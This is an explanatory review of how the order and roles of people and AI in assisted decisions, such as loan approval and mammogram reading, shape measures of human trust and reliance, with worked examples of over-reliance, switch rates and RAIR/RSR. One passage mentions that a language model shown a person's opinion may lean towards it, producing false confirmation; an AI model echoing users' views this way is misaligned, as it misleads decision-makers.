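# Decision flows in AI-assisted decisions: how the order and roles of people and AI shape measures of reliance

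## What are decision flows, trust and reliance?

Banks, hospitals, courts and employers use AI systems to advise their decision-makers. The AI predicts something about a case, such as whether a borrower will repay or a defendant will reoffend, and a person decides what to do. Researchers call this AI-assisted decision-making, and much of their work concerns how far people follow the predictions and whether they follow the right ones. A decision flow is the order in which the person and the AI contribute to a decision, and the role each plays.

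A loan officer has to judge whether an applicant will repay. The file lists the applicant's income, debts and repayment history, and the bank has an AI system that predicts either repayment or default. In one version, the officer first sees a prediction of default at the top of the file, then reads the rest and refuses the loan. In another, the officer reads the same file without the prediction, concludes that the applicant will repay, and enters that answer. The screen then shows the prediction of default, and the officer reconsiders, changes the answer and refuses the loan.

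The applicant is refused in both versions, but the bank's records differ. In the first version, the bank has a prediction and a matching decision, so nobody can tell whether the prediction influenced the officer or whether the debts alone would have led to the refusal. In the second, the bank also has the officer's view from before the prediction appeared, so the records show that it changed.

The version with the prediction already in the file is a one-step flow, in which the person sees the AI's advice together with the case and answers once. The other is a two-step flow, in which the person gives an initial answer, sees the advice, and then makes a final decision. "Advice" here means any output relevant to the answer, including a prediction with no recommendation. Other flows include those where the person has to ask for the advice and those where the AI decides alone.

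### Reliance, and when it is appropriate

Reliance is behaviour, and a person relies on the AI when their final decision follows its advice. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The loan officer over-relies by following the AI's advice to refuse a loan to an applicant who would have repaid it, and under-relies by lending when the AI has correctly predicted default.

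Both terms need a correct answer to check against, but in lending that answer may come late or never. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021), a survey of 83 experimental papers, points out that a lender may learn only after weeks, months or years that a decision was wrong. If the officer refuses a loan, the bank never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using old loans whose outcomes are already recorded.

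Researchers do not all use these terms in the same way. Eckhardt and colleagues also describe a narrower usage from two-step experiments, in which a person over-relies only by changing a correct initial answer to an incorrect one after incorrect advice. Suppose the officer wrongly expected a default before seeing the AI make the same wrong prediction, and then kept that answer. The broad definition counts this as over-reliance, but the narrow one does not because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, reliance cannot be inferred when the initial decision and the advice already agree. A percentage for over-reliance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of all cases, of cases with wrong advice, or only of cases where the person started out right and the AI was wrong.

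Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and not when it is wrong, as far as the person can tell the two apart. If an AI is right about 95 applicants in 100 and an officer copies every prediction, the officer accepts all the correct advice and gets 95 decisions right without ever distinguishing good advice from bad. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call this mere compliance. They favour a definition based on the person's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

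The usual goal of appropriate reliance is complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. This is a demanding standard. Suppose the officer alone judges 70 applicants in 100 correctly, the AI alone 80, and the officer with the AI's help 76. The help has improved the officer's work, but the bank would still do better to let the AI decide, and only a joint score above 80 would count as complementarity. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls the outcome "augmentation" when assistance improves the person's decisions, "impairment" when it worsens them, and "automation" when the AI should replace the person.

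*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo and colleagues, 2024) defines how well the person and the AI could have done together as the score from optimally combining the information in both their predictions. Calculating this benchmark assumes access to what the person predicted before seeing the advice. A two-step flow records that prediction for every case, but with a one-step flow the experimenter has to get it some other way.

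### Trust as an attitude

The research literature mostly separates trust from reliance, although in everyday speech we would say that an officer who keeps following the AI trusts it. The distinction goes back to *Trust in automation* (2004), an article by Lee and See on autopilots, plant controllers and similar machinery. They define trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In their model, which borrows from social psychology, beliefs about a system shape a person's attitude towards it, the attitude shapes the intention to use it, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow.

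Circumstances often keep people from relying on automation they trust. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on a system they distrust. Eckhardt and colleagues give the example of a judge who distrusts COMPAS, a system that American courts have used to predict reoffending, but still bases a sentence on it because there is no alternative or to pass on some of the responsibility. A loan officer might also follow an AI they distrust if the bank demands a written justification for every departure from its prediction.

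Some researchers nonetheless treat behaviour as a better measure of trust than self-reports because they consider it more objective. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, found this argument in many of the 96 studies they reviewed. They reply that people may hand work to a system simply to reduce their own workload. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) similarly avoids using the rate at which programmers accept AI-written code as a measure of trust, because acceptance is a behaviour and trust is an attitude. The objection seems right. Counting how often people follow advice is a good way to measure that behaviour, but separate evidence is needed to show why they follow it.

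Papers also differ in how they use these terms, and many leave them undefined. Only 22 of the 83 papers that Vereschak and colleagues surveyed define trust. Their catalogue of measures uses "compliance" for following a recommendation and "reliance" for asking for one, so "over-reliance" means asking for advice when it costs too much. This is a different measure from over-reliance in studies of whether people accept wrong recommendations, so the two shouldn't be compared directly.

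### What the questionnaires ask

If trust is an attitude, the obvious way to measure it is to ask people. The most common questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Respondents rate twelve statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Researchers usually reverse the scores on the negative statements and then average all twelve.

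Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) entry note that the scale's developers tested single words but published whole statements, without reporting how they got from one to the other. Later tests on AI partly support the scale. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath and colleagues (2025) had people read short descriptions of AI applications, such as a self-driving car or a medical diagnosis app, in which the system performed well or badly. Trust scores were much higher for the systems that performed well, and they strongly predicted whether people said they would use the system. Nobody in these studies used one, so the studies did not test whether the scores predict behaviour.

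The scale's single average is a weaker point. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested the scale with 1,485 participants, who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The data fitted two dimensions, with seven items for trust and five for distrust, rather than one running from distrust to trust. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, though they warn that the reversed wording of some items might have produced them, and they still consider the total score usable. Reporting two scores looks safer, because an officer may think the AI dependable for salaried applicants but suspect it of mishandling the self-employed, and an average would show this as moderate trust.

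A different questionnaire, by Körber (2018), is also called "Trust in Automation". It has subscales and a five-point answer format. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) adapted it with statements such as "I can easily predict the system's behavior based on my interactions". "Trust in Automation" scores in two papers may therefore be based on answers to different statements.

The Human-Computer Trust scale of Madsen and Gregor (2000) more closely fits the situation of taking advice. Its 25 items fall into five groups: perceived reliability, perceived technical competence, perceived understandability, faith, and personal attachment. One item reads "The system always provides the advice I require to make my decision". According to Aalto University's *Human Computer trust* page, the scale covers both cognitive and affective trust, and the affective items are the stronger indicators. Many researchers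 modify the scale they choose. In the survey by Vereschak and colleagues, 19 of the 32 papers with multi-item questionnaires had modified the original, and eight of those 19 did not report the changes.

The timing of a trust questionnaire matters as much as its wording. Among 55 studies with questionnaires, Vereschak and colleagues counted 22 that gave them after the whole interaction, 13 that gave them after every trial (each single decision), and only five that gave the same one before and after the interaction. Answering twelve statements after every loan file would be tiring, so McGrath and colleagues produced a three-item version that covers only people's confidence in the assistant, how reliable they find it and whether they feel able to trust it. A score from the end of a session describes the officer's general view of the AI, but reliance varies from case to case, so that score cannot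 explain why the officer followed the advice on one file and ignored it on the next.

### Calibrated trust

Trust can be too high as well as too low. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities "overtrust" and trust that falls short of them "distrust". Wischnewski and colleagues describe the same idea as a match between perceived and actual trustworthiness.

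Measuring the match is harder than defining it, because a 5 on a seven-point scale does not translate into a particular error rate. Most of the studies in Wischnewski and colleagues' review compare groups, and if people rate a reliable system above an unreliable one, the researchers call their trust calibrated. But people could rank the systems correctly and still overrate both. Other studies correlate trust with reliability as the reliability varies, which shows how sensitive people are to changes but not whether they overreact. A smaller number work out an ideal behaviour and measure departures from it. In one experiment, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could either check an image themselves or leave it to an automated aid, with credit for both speed and accuracy. Because the experimenters knew the aid's reliability, they could class handing over 18 images as over-trust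 and handing over only 10 as under-trust. This method makes the ideal explicit, but it again measures behaviour, which workload and other motives also affect.

Even perfectly calibrated trust would not guarantee appropriate reliance. An officer may know that the AI is right about four applicants in five without knowing which ones it gets wrong. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) therefore concludes that a trust score, high or low, cannot by itself establish good judgement.

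### The judge and the advisor

The two-step experiment is older than the research on AI advice. Psychologists who studied how people take advice from other people used what Sniezek and Buckley (1995) called a judge-advisor system. The advisor offers an opinion, and the judge makes the decision and is free to use the opinion or not. In the variant most relevant here, the judge gives one estimate before hearing the advisor and a final one afterward. The difference between the two estimates indicates how much the advice influenced the judge.

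Researchers later put an AI in the advisor's place. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) dates the surge of such studies to around 2020 and notes that they typically involve models that predict a single label, as the bank's system does. In a recent example, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation in plain language. To show that they had read the explanation, they had to pick out the features it highlighted. Finally, they made their prediction and rated their confidence again.

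Studies that measure appropriate reliance now normally ask people to decide before they see the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of 22 studies, though their selection favoured it because several of the measures they looked for require an initial answer. In the broader set that Vereschak and colleagues surveyed, 14 studies collected a decision before the advice, while 46 only presented a recommendation. Vereschak and colleagues add that people outside the laboratory rarely get a recommendation after they have decided. In all seven papers in their survey that tested working prototypes, people saw the advice immediately. The experiments that reveal most about reliance may therefore put people in a situation that few of them encounter at work.

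Different decision flows yield figures that are not interchangeable. Suppose two loan officers, Ada and Ben, each judge the same 100 files with the same AI, and each ends up agreeing with it on 85. A one-step flow records an agreement rate of 85% for both and shows no difference between them. Now suppose they had also entered initial answers, and that doing so had not changed their final decisions (experiments would have to test whether it does). Ada initially agreed with the AI on 70 files and switched to its answer on 15 of the other 30, or 50% of her initial disagreements. Ben initially agreed on 40 and switched on 45 of the other 60, or 75%. If Ada used a different AI that errs on other applicants, her number of initial disagreements would change even if her habits did not. A reliance figure therefore depends on the person, the AI and the flow, and a difference between two published figures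 may come from any of them.

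## Which flows do people and AI follow, and who does what in each?

To compare Ada's figures with another bank's, we need to know which flow each bank used, but researchers describe flows in many different terms. Gomez and colleagues (2025) tried to supply a common vocabulary in *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*. They collected 105 papers, published between 2013 and June 2023, on experiments in which people made complete decisions with an AI's help. They left out robots and games. Some experiments compared several set-ups, so the papers contained 131 separate sequences of interaction.

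### Building blocks

Gomez and colleagues split each sequence into building blocks, each made up of an action and its result. The most important distinction is between predicting and deciding. A person or an AI predicts by working out an answer from the case alone. A person decides by weighing the case and the help received, then settling the final answer. In a one-step flow, the AI predicts and the loan officer decides. In a two-step flow, the officer first predicts, which gives the initial answer, then the AI predicts, and then the officer decides.

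The other blocks describe actions other than giving an answer. The AI can "display" supporting information, such as an explanation or a confidence level, or "provide" options on a side question that bears on the decision. Either side can "request" an answer or more information. The person can "collect" facts about the case for the AI, or "modify" its output. To "delegate" is to choose whether to keep a case or hand it to the other side.

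### Seven patterns

Gomez and colleagues derive seven patterns from the combinations that recur. The most common is AI-first assistance, their name for the one-step flow, which they found in 67 of the 131 sequences. In one example, an AI predicted whether a student would pass or fail, and participants saw this prediction and the student's data before deciding. They found AI-follow assistance, the two-step flow, in 28 sequences. In one of these, participants predicted the outcome of a speed date, saw the AI's prediction and answered again.

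In request-driven assistance (25 sequences), the person has to ask for help, but people were rarely free to do without the AI. In 14 of these sequences, people could request the AI's answer itself, and the request was optional in only three. In the other 11 of the 14, people could choose when to get the advice but not whether to get it. One of the three optional cases was a house-hunting task, in which participants could search on their own or ask the AI, and could then submit its suggestion directly or check it first.

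In secondary assistance (16 sequences), the AI gives relevant information but doesn't answer the question the person has to decide. For example, clinicians who had to predict diabetes in pregnancy saw an AI's rating of the patient's risk as low or high. Whether assistance counts as secondary or AI-first depends on how the experimenter words the decision. A prediction of default is a direct answer if a loan officer has to say whether the applicant will repay, but secondary assistance if the officer has to say whether to lend. To measure reliance in the second case, researchers first need to know how much risk the bank will accept, because otherwise they can't tell whether "lend" agrees with "30% risk of default".

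Delegation appears in nine sequences. In one study, participants could pick stocks themselves or hand part of their money to an AI to invest. In some of the experiments, people delegated without seeing the AI's answer beforehand or being able to check it later. In others, the AI assigned some of the cases to the person.

The remaining patterns involve more back-and-forth between the person and the AI. In user-guided adjustments (nine sequences), the person changes something and the AI's output changes in response. For example, participants altered a defendant's details and saw how the predicted risk of reoffending changed. Some systems instead stored people's corrections to improve the model later. In AI-guided dialogue (six sequences), the AI asks for information until it has enough to propose an answer. One such system went through a bird's features with the user and then suggested what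 kind it was.

The patterns overlap, so the seven counts add up to 160 for 131 sequences. Ten sequences, for example, were both AI-first and request-driven. People chose when to see the AI's answer but did not have to record their own first. An analyst therefore can't tell whether an initial answer exists just from knowing that a flow is request-driven.

These counts show what researchers build, which depends on what they want to find out. Gomez and colleagues suggest that AI-first assistance is popular because it straightforwardly shows the effect of adding an AI, and that AI-follow assistance is common because researchers want to isolate the AI's influence. The balance is different in a collection restricted to reliance, the 55 papers that Schaschek, Spatscheck and Winkelmann (2024) classified in the *Supplementary Material* to their taxonomy of reliance experiments. The advice came before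 the participant's own answer in 26 of them and after it in 29.

How often each flow appears also varies with the kind of task. Among generic tasks, such as labelling images, Gomez and colleagues found 21 AI-first sequences and two AI-follow ones. Among artificial tasks, invented for an experiment, they found seven AI-first and eight AI-follow. In healthcare the figures were 14 and four. Comparing average reliance across all published one-step studies with the average across all two-step studies would therefore mix the effect of the flow with the effect of the task. Only experiments that run both flows on the same task can separate the two effects.

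### Adviser, peer or decision-maker

Decision flows with the same order of answers can differ in whose answer counts. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) kept the order fixed and varied the roles. Its 270 participants used eight facts about a person, including age, education and occupation, to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the part of the experiment that involved the AI, participants recorded their own prediction and their confidence in it, then saw the AI's prediction and confidence. The AI was right on 32 of the 40 cases.

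The next step differed between groups. When the AI was an adviser, the participant made the final decision. When it was a peer, the system adopted the answer with the higher confidence and broke ties at random. When it was the decision-maker under human supervision, its prediction automatically became the final decision.

Suppose a loan officer is 70% sure that an applicant will repay, and the AI predicts default with 80% confidence. If the AI is an adviser, the officer can still approve the loan. If it is a peer or the decision-maker, the bank refuses the loan whatever the officer now thinks. The bank's records of a refusal are the same under all three arrangements: the officer expected repayment, the AI predicted default, and the bank refused. Only the adviser arrangement lets someone reading these records conclude that the officer followed the AI's advice.

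When measuring reliance, Li and colleagues attribute over-reliance in the peer group to the rule that combines the answers. They do not measure reliance in the supervision group, because the AI always made the final decisions. The term "supervision" overstates the role of these participants, who could only watch. The researchers reason that supervisors seldom intervene, and that when they do, the situation is essentially the same as having an adviser. But this reasoning leaves out a central part of a supervisor's work, noticing when to step in.

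They also found that participants' confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's, with no significant difference between the roles. In the peer arrangement, the rule chooses between two answers by comparing their confidence levels, so the comparison becomes less informative as those levels converge.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) proposes a similar division and derives most arrangements from three basic workflows: the AI assists the person, a rule combines their two answers, or one side handles the whole case. Astronomers used the second workflow to find supernovae, combining volunteers' classifications with a neural network's. The rule can combine answers without either side seeing the other's, so this workflow involves no advice or reliance. Online platforms often use the third workflow for moderation, with a model handling obviously prohibited posts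 and passing ambiguous ones to a person.

Policy documents and medical papers often describe roles by the human's position relative to a "loop". *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (Woolley, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses "human in the loop" when a person decides with the AI's output, "human on the loop" when people oversee an AI that acts, and "human out of the loop" when the AI acts without oversight. One-step and two-step flows both put the human in the loop, so readers can't tell from that phrase alone who answered first.

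### Readers and triage in radiology

Radiologists had their own names for these flows before most of this research began. They "read" images, and software that marks suspicious areas is a kind of reader. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), advises manufacturers on how to test such software. It describes a second-reader device as one that shows its marks only after the clinician has read the image without it. The clinician then reads the image again, so this is a two-step flow. With a device for concurrent reading, the marks are available at any time during the reading. Concurrent reading is usually equated with the one-step flow, but the match is loose because a radiologist may study the image for a while before looking at the marks.

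In breast screening, where many programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, "second reader" can mean an AI that replaces one of them. The first radiologist may then never reconsider their reading, whereas a second-reader AI in the FDA's sense prompts a radiologist to do so. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes a "supporting reader" workflow, tested in simulation, in which the AI serves as the second reader only if it agrees with the first radiologist. If it disagrees, a second radiologist reads the mammogram.

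"Triage" is ambiguous too. A companion FDA guidance gives the example of software that identifies normal scans that no clinician then needs to review, which is delegation. The US regulation on triage software, published on FindLaw, describes a program that notifies clinicians about urgent images so that they can read those first. This program doesn't remove any cases from review, but it can influence the reading, because a radiologist who opens a scan after an alert already knows that the AI has flagged a possible problem. The review of radiology workflows makes this point about trainees, who lose the chance to assess the scan without a hint.

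The table matches up the names for the main flows. "Human-first" is another common label for the two-step flow.

| Flow | Gomez and colleagues | Radiology | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step: advice comes with the case, and the person answers once | AI-first assistance | Concurrent reading | Concurrent paradigm, one-step workflow |
| Two-step: the person answers, sees the advice and answers again | AI-follow assistance | Second reader, if the same radiologist reads twice | Sequential paradigm, two-step workflow, human-first |
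| On request: the person asks for the advice | Request-driven AI assistance | – | – |
| Delegation: one side takes the whole case | Delegation | Triage, if it removes cases | Human out of the loop, if the AI decides and nobody oversees it |
| Supervision: the AI decides and a person watches | No separate pattern | – | Human on the loop |
| Combination: a rule merges two answers | Other patterns | – | AI as peer |

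### Five questions that describe a flow

Agreed names for decision flows help only if researchers report what happened in their studies. Woolley and colleagues had two human reviewers and six language models classify 15 clinical trials of AI from their public registry entries. The order of events and the degree of human oversight were hard to determine, and agreement was lowest on whether the AI followed the human and whether a human was on the loop. Gomez and colleagues had the same trouble with some published papers and had to interpret what the participants had done.

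Answering five questions avoids most of this trouble: who answers, who sees what and when, who may change what, who makes the final decision, and what happens when the answers disagree. The table applies these questions to two flows in which humans answer before the AI's output appears. One is the adviser condition of Li and colleagues. The other is an "additional reader" workflow that several breast-screening sites adopted in routine practice and that the radiology review also describes. To "recall" a woman means to call her back for further tests.

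| Question | AI as adviser on income | AI as additional reader of mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers? | The participant and the AI | Two radiologists and the AI, and in some cases an arbitrator |
| Who sees what, and when? | The participant sees the AI's prediction and confidence after recording their own | The AI's result comes into play once both radiologists have finished |
| Who may change what? | The participant may change their own answer | The arbitrator may overturn a joint decision not to recall |
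| Who has the last word? | The participant | The arbitrator on cases the AI sends on, and the usual screening process on the rest |
| What happens on disagreement? | The participant chooses | If both radiologists clear a woman and the AI flags her, the case goes to the arbitrator. If both recall her and the AI does not flag her, the recall stands |

Both flows are AI-follow assistance if classified only by the order of events, but they produce different data. In the income task, the person who gave the initial answer reconsiders every disagreement, so an analyst can calculate a switch rate. In the screening workflow, the two radiologists never revise their answers. An analyst could calculate how often the arbitrator sides with the AI, but that rate would reflect a third person's judgement and cover only disagreements in one direction. It would not show whether the radiologists would have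 dropped an unnecessary recall if they had heard that the AI found nothing.

Designs also differ in whether the AI sees the person's opinion. Older systems typically made their predictions from the case data alone, but a language model can read the person's opinion first. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviews 113 papers from 2023 to 2025 on decisions made with language models and identifies 17 roles for the model. One is the "second opinion", for which some designs show the model the person's view and others withhold it. Chappidi and colleagues warn of false confirmation, since a model that has seen the loan officer's opinion may lean towards it. A high agreement rate may then mean that the AI is following the officer.

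Another role is the "counterargument", in which the model argues for the next best alternative, usually after the person has recorded a decision. This resembles a two-step flow, but the model's task is to oppose the person's choice. If it argues for refusal because a loan officer chose approval, its output is not a prediction that the applicant will default, so an officer who keeps the approval has not rejected the AI's judgement of the case. A "decision scaffolder" breaks the problem into steps and may never offer an answer to accept or reject.

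### What a description of the flow leaves out

The five questions assume that someone has fixed the flow in advance. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026) points out that users of open-ended tools, such as general chatbots, decide prompt by prompt what to hand over and how the AI should contribute. One loan officer might paste in a file and ask for a verdict, which is a one-step flow. Another at the same bank, using the same tool, might write an assessment first and then ask what the assessment has overlooked, which is close to a two-step flow. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (2026) treats interactions as relationships that adapt during use, with the AI acting sometimes as a peer and sometimes as a coach or provocateur. A single label for a whole session would hide those changes.

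Two identical flows can also differ in what is at stake. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists risk, required expertise and subjectivity among the task features that affect how far a result generalises. Schaschek and colleagues classed the task as low-stakes in 44 of the 55 papers they examined, and in 40 papers participants received no feedback on whether their decisions were right. A loan officer who will have to explain a default to a manager next year faces different stakes from a participant who earns a small bonus for correct answers, even if both see the same screens in the same order.

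The patterns also leave out time pressure, because they show the order of events but not how long each one takes. An officer with 20 minutes per file probably thinks about the initial answer, but an officer with one minute may enter a guess just to make the advice appear. The bank will store both as initial answers, so an analyst could mistake a switch away from the guess for strong reliance on the AI.

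Reliance may also change with repeated use. Participants made several decisions in 47 of the papers that Schaschek and colleagues classified, but a series of experimental trials differs from months of work with one system. The radiology review suggests that an expert who at first distrusts an AI may come to rely on it too heavily as it grows familiar, and may lose confidence in their own reading. If so, an officer's switch rate in the first week with an AI would not predict the rate a year later, even if the flow stayed the same.

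## What can be measured when the person answers before seeing the advice?

In a two-step flow, researchers record the person's initial answer, the AI's advice and the final decision for every case. If they know the correct answer, they can mark each of the three as right or wrong, which gives eight possible outcomes for a yes/no case. Most measures of reliance in this flow are fractions calculated from the counts of these outcomes.

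The need for this record explains why 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used the two-step flow. Four used the one-step flow, and some of those used both.

### Eight outcomes, three sets of labels

Suppose Clara, a loan officer, judges 100 old files whose outcomes the bank knows. Before seeing any advice, she is right on 70 files, and the AI is right on 80. Both are right on 58 files and both are wrong on 8. Only Clara is right on 12, and only the AI is right on 22. After seeing the advice, Clara switches to the AI's answer on 11 of the 22 files where it alone was right, and on 3 of the 12 where she alone was right. She never changes an answer that matches the AI's.

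The table sorts Clara's files into the eight outcomes. The labels come from three "views" of reliance that Raees and Papangelis found in the literature.

| Initial answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Clara's files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial reliance | 58 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | – | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
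| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 11 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 11 |
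| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | – | Detrimental reliance | 8 |

The traditional view compares the final decision with the advice and ignores the initial answer. It uses the broad senses of over-reliance and under-reliance and counts every right decision as appropriate reliance. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, object that this mixes true reliance with outcomes that would have occurred without the AI. For example, Clara got the eight files in her last row wrong before the advice appeared.

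Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) present the appropriateness view in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They think it makes an ethical difference whether AI advice led someone to abandon a correct answer or the person would have been wrong anyway. Their scheme labels only the four outcomes in which the person's initial answer differs from the advice, since reliance can't be inferred when the initial answer, the advice and the final decision are all the same. If the person abandons an initial answer that matches the advice, the final decision follows neither, and they doubt that "reliance" is the right word for this.

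Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, proposed the dominance view to measure an AI's influence on human judgement, good or bad. It has a label for every outcome. "Beneficial" or "detrimental" indicates whether the final decision is right, and the rest of the label describes how the person treated the advice. The 11 files on which Clara gave up a wrong answer for a right one therefore count as "beneficial over-reliance", which is an odd term because elsewhere over-reliance always means that something went wrong.

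Of the 22 papers in the review, ten took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Only two of the 22 lacked a two-step experiment, so at least eight of the ten traditional papers had one. These papers had people answer before seeing the advice, but used a definition of over-reliance that ignores the initial answer.

### The basic measures

The next table gives the formulas for the common measures, with Clara's results.

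| Measure | Formula | Clara's result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right final decisions ÷ all cases | 78 of 100 = 78% |
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the advice ÷ all cases | 80 of 100 = 80% |
| Switch rate | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 14 of 34 = 41% |
| Accuracy on initial disagreements | Right final decisions after an initial disagreement ÷ initial disagreements | 20 of 34 = 59% |
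| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches from a wrong answer to correct advice ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right | 11 of 22 = 50% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong | 9 of 12 = 75% |

Only 14 of Clara's 80 matches with the AI came from a change of mind. The switch rate covers only those changes, but it counts good and bad ones alike. If Clara had switched on 2 of the 22 files where only the AI was right and on all 12 where only she was right, her switch rate would still be 41%, but her accuracy would have fallen from 70% to 60%.

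Accuracy on initial disagreements reflects whether the changes were good. Clara scored 59% on those 34 files, between the 35% she would have scored alone and the 65% the AI would have scored alone. RAIR and RSR split this figure into her response to correct advice and her response to wrong advice, respectively.

RAIR and RSR are hard to interpret separately. Someone who always switches has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who never switches has the reverse. Someone who switches on a coin toss scores about 50% on both. In general, if a person's switching has nothing to do with whether the advice is right, the two add up to about 100%. Clara's add up to 125% because she could tell good advice from bad to some extent, switching on half of the disagreements where the AI was right and only a quarter of those where it was wrong.

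The same sum casts doubt on how Schemmer and colleagues interpret the experiment in which they introduced the two measures. Each of their 199 participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's prediction for each and answered again. Half of them also saw explanations that highlighted the words behind the predictions. Without explanations, RAIR was about 30% and RSR about 72%, which add up to just over 100%. The researchers take the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But people switched on about 30% of the disagreements where the advice was right and about 28% of those where it was wrong, so the high RSR mostly shows that they stuck to their answers whatever the AI predicted.

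With explanations, RAIR rose to 39%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, and RSR did not change significantly (69%). Their sum rose to 108%, a small improvement in people's ability to tell correct from incorrect advice. Neither the agreement rate nor the switch rate could have shown this improvement.

RAIR and RSR also help show whether a person and an AI achieve complementary performance. Clara gains on the AI alone when she keeps a right answer against wrong advice, and falls behind it when she rejects correct advice. Schemmer and colleagues show that the pair beats the AI alone if RSR times the number of cases where only the person was right exceeds (1 − RAIR) times the number where only the AI was right. For Clara the two sides are 9 and 11, so she finishes two points below the AI's 80%. This condition applies only if nobody changes an answer the AI shares. It also does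 not compare the pair with the person alone. Clara does better with the AI than alone because her 11 good switches outnumber her 3 bad ones.

Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for people who reach complementary performance, which Clara does not. By their standard, no single pair of RAIR and RSR values is always good enough, because the result depends on how many cases of each kind there are. They also note that if a person could not detect any pattern in an AI's errors, the best policy is always to follow an AI that is better on average. Clara would then have an RSR of 0% and an accuracy of 80%. A low RSR is therefore a fault only when people had some way to spot the errors.

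When there are more than two possible answers, as in ten of the 22 papers in the review, the eight outcomes don't cover every case, because the person and the AI can both be wrong and still disagree. Suppose a doctor first diagnoses pneumonia, the AI suggests bronchitis, and the patient has neither. If the doctor changes to bronchitis, the switch rate goes up, but RAIR and RSR exclude the case because neither the doctor's first diagnosis nor the AI's suggestion was correct.

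### Why over-reliance is 55% and also 25%

The AI is wrong on 20 of Clara's files, and her final decision matches the wrong advice on 11 of them. Her over-reliance is 55% by the traditional definition. Schemmer and colleagues would look only at the 12 files on which she was right before the wrong advice appeared. She switched to the wrong advice on 3 of these, or 25%, which is 100% minus her RSR.

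The gap comes from the 8 files that both got wrong, which the traditional figure includes in its numerator and denominator and the narrower figure leaves out. A harder set of files would contain more of these shared errors, so Clara's traditional over-reliance would rise even if she responded to disagreement exactly as before.

Under-reliance changes in the opposite direction. Clara rejected correct advice on 11 files, which is 14% of the 80 files with correct advice but 50% of the 22 where her first answer was wrong. A manager who sees 55% over-reliance and 14% under-reliance will conclude that Clara follows the AI too readily, and may train her to be more sceptical, while a manager who sees 25% and 50% for the same files will conclude that she is too stubborn.

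The bank should use the 55% figure if it wants to know what proportion of the AI's errors get past its staff, since a shared error harms an applicant as much as any other. That figure is misleading as a measure of how the advice affected Clara's judgement, for which 25% is closer. When planning her training, the bank should use the figures for initial disagreements, because in those cases she had to choose between her own view and the AI's.

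Raees and Papangelis give another version in the appendix to their review, dividing the number of right answers changed to wrong ones by the number of initial disagreements. Clara's over-reliance is then 3 of 34, or 9%. A paper could therefore report her over-reliance as 55%, 25% or 9% for the same 100 decisions.

### Numerical estimates

When the answer is a number, a person can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

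weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose Clara thinks an applicant can afford to borrow $20,000, the AI suggests $30,000, and she settles on $24,000. She has moved $4,000 of a possible $10,000, so the weight of advice is 0.4. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. A related measure, the weight of own estimate, divides the distance between the advice and the final estimate by the distance between the advice and the initial one. Here it is 0.6.

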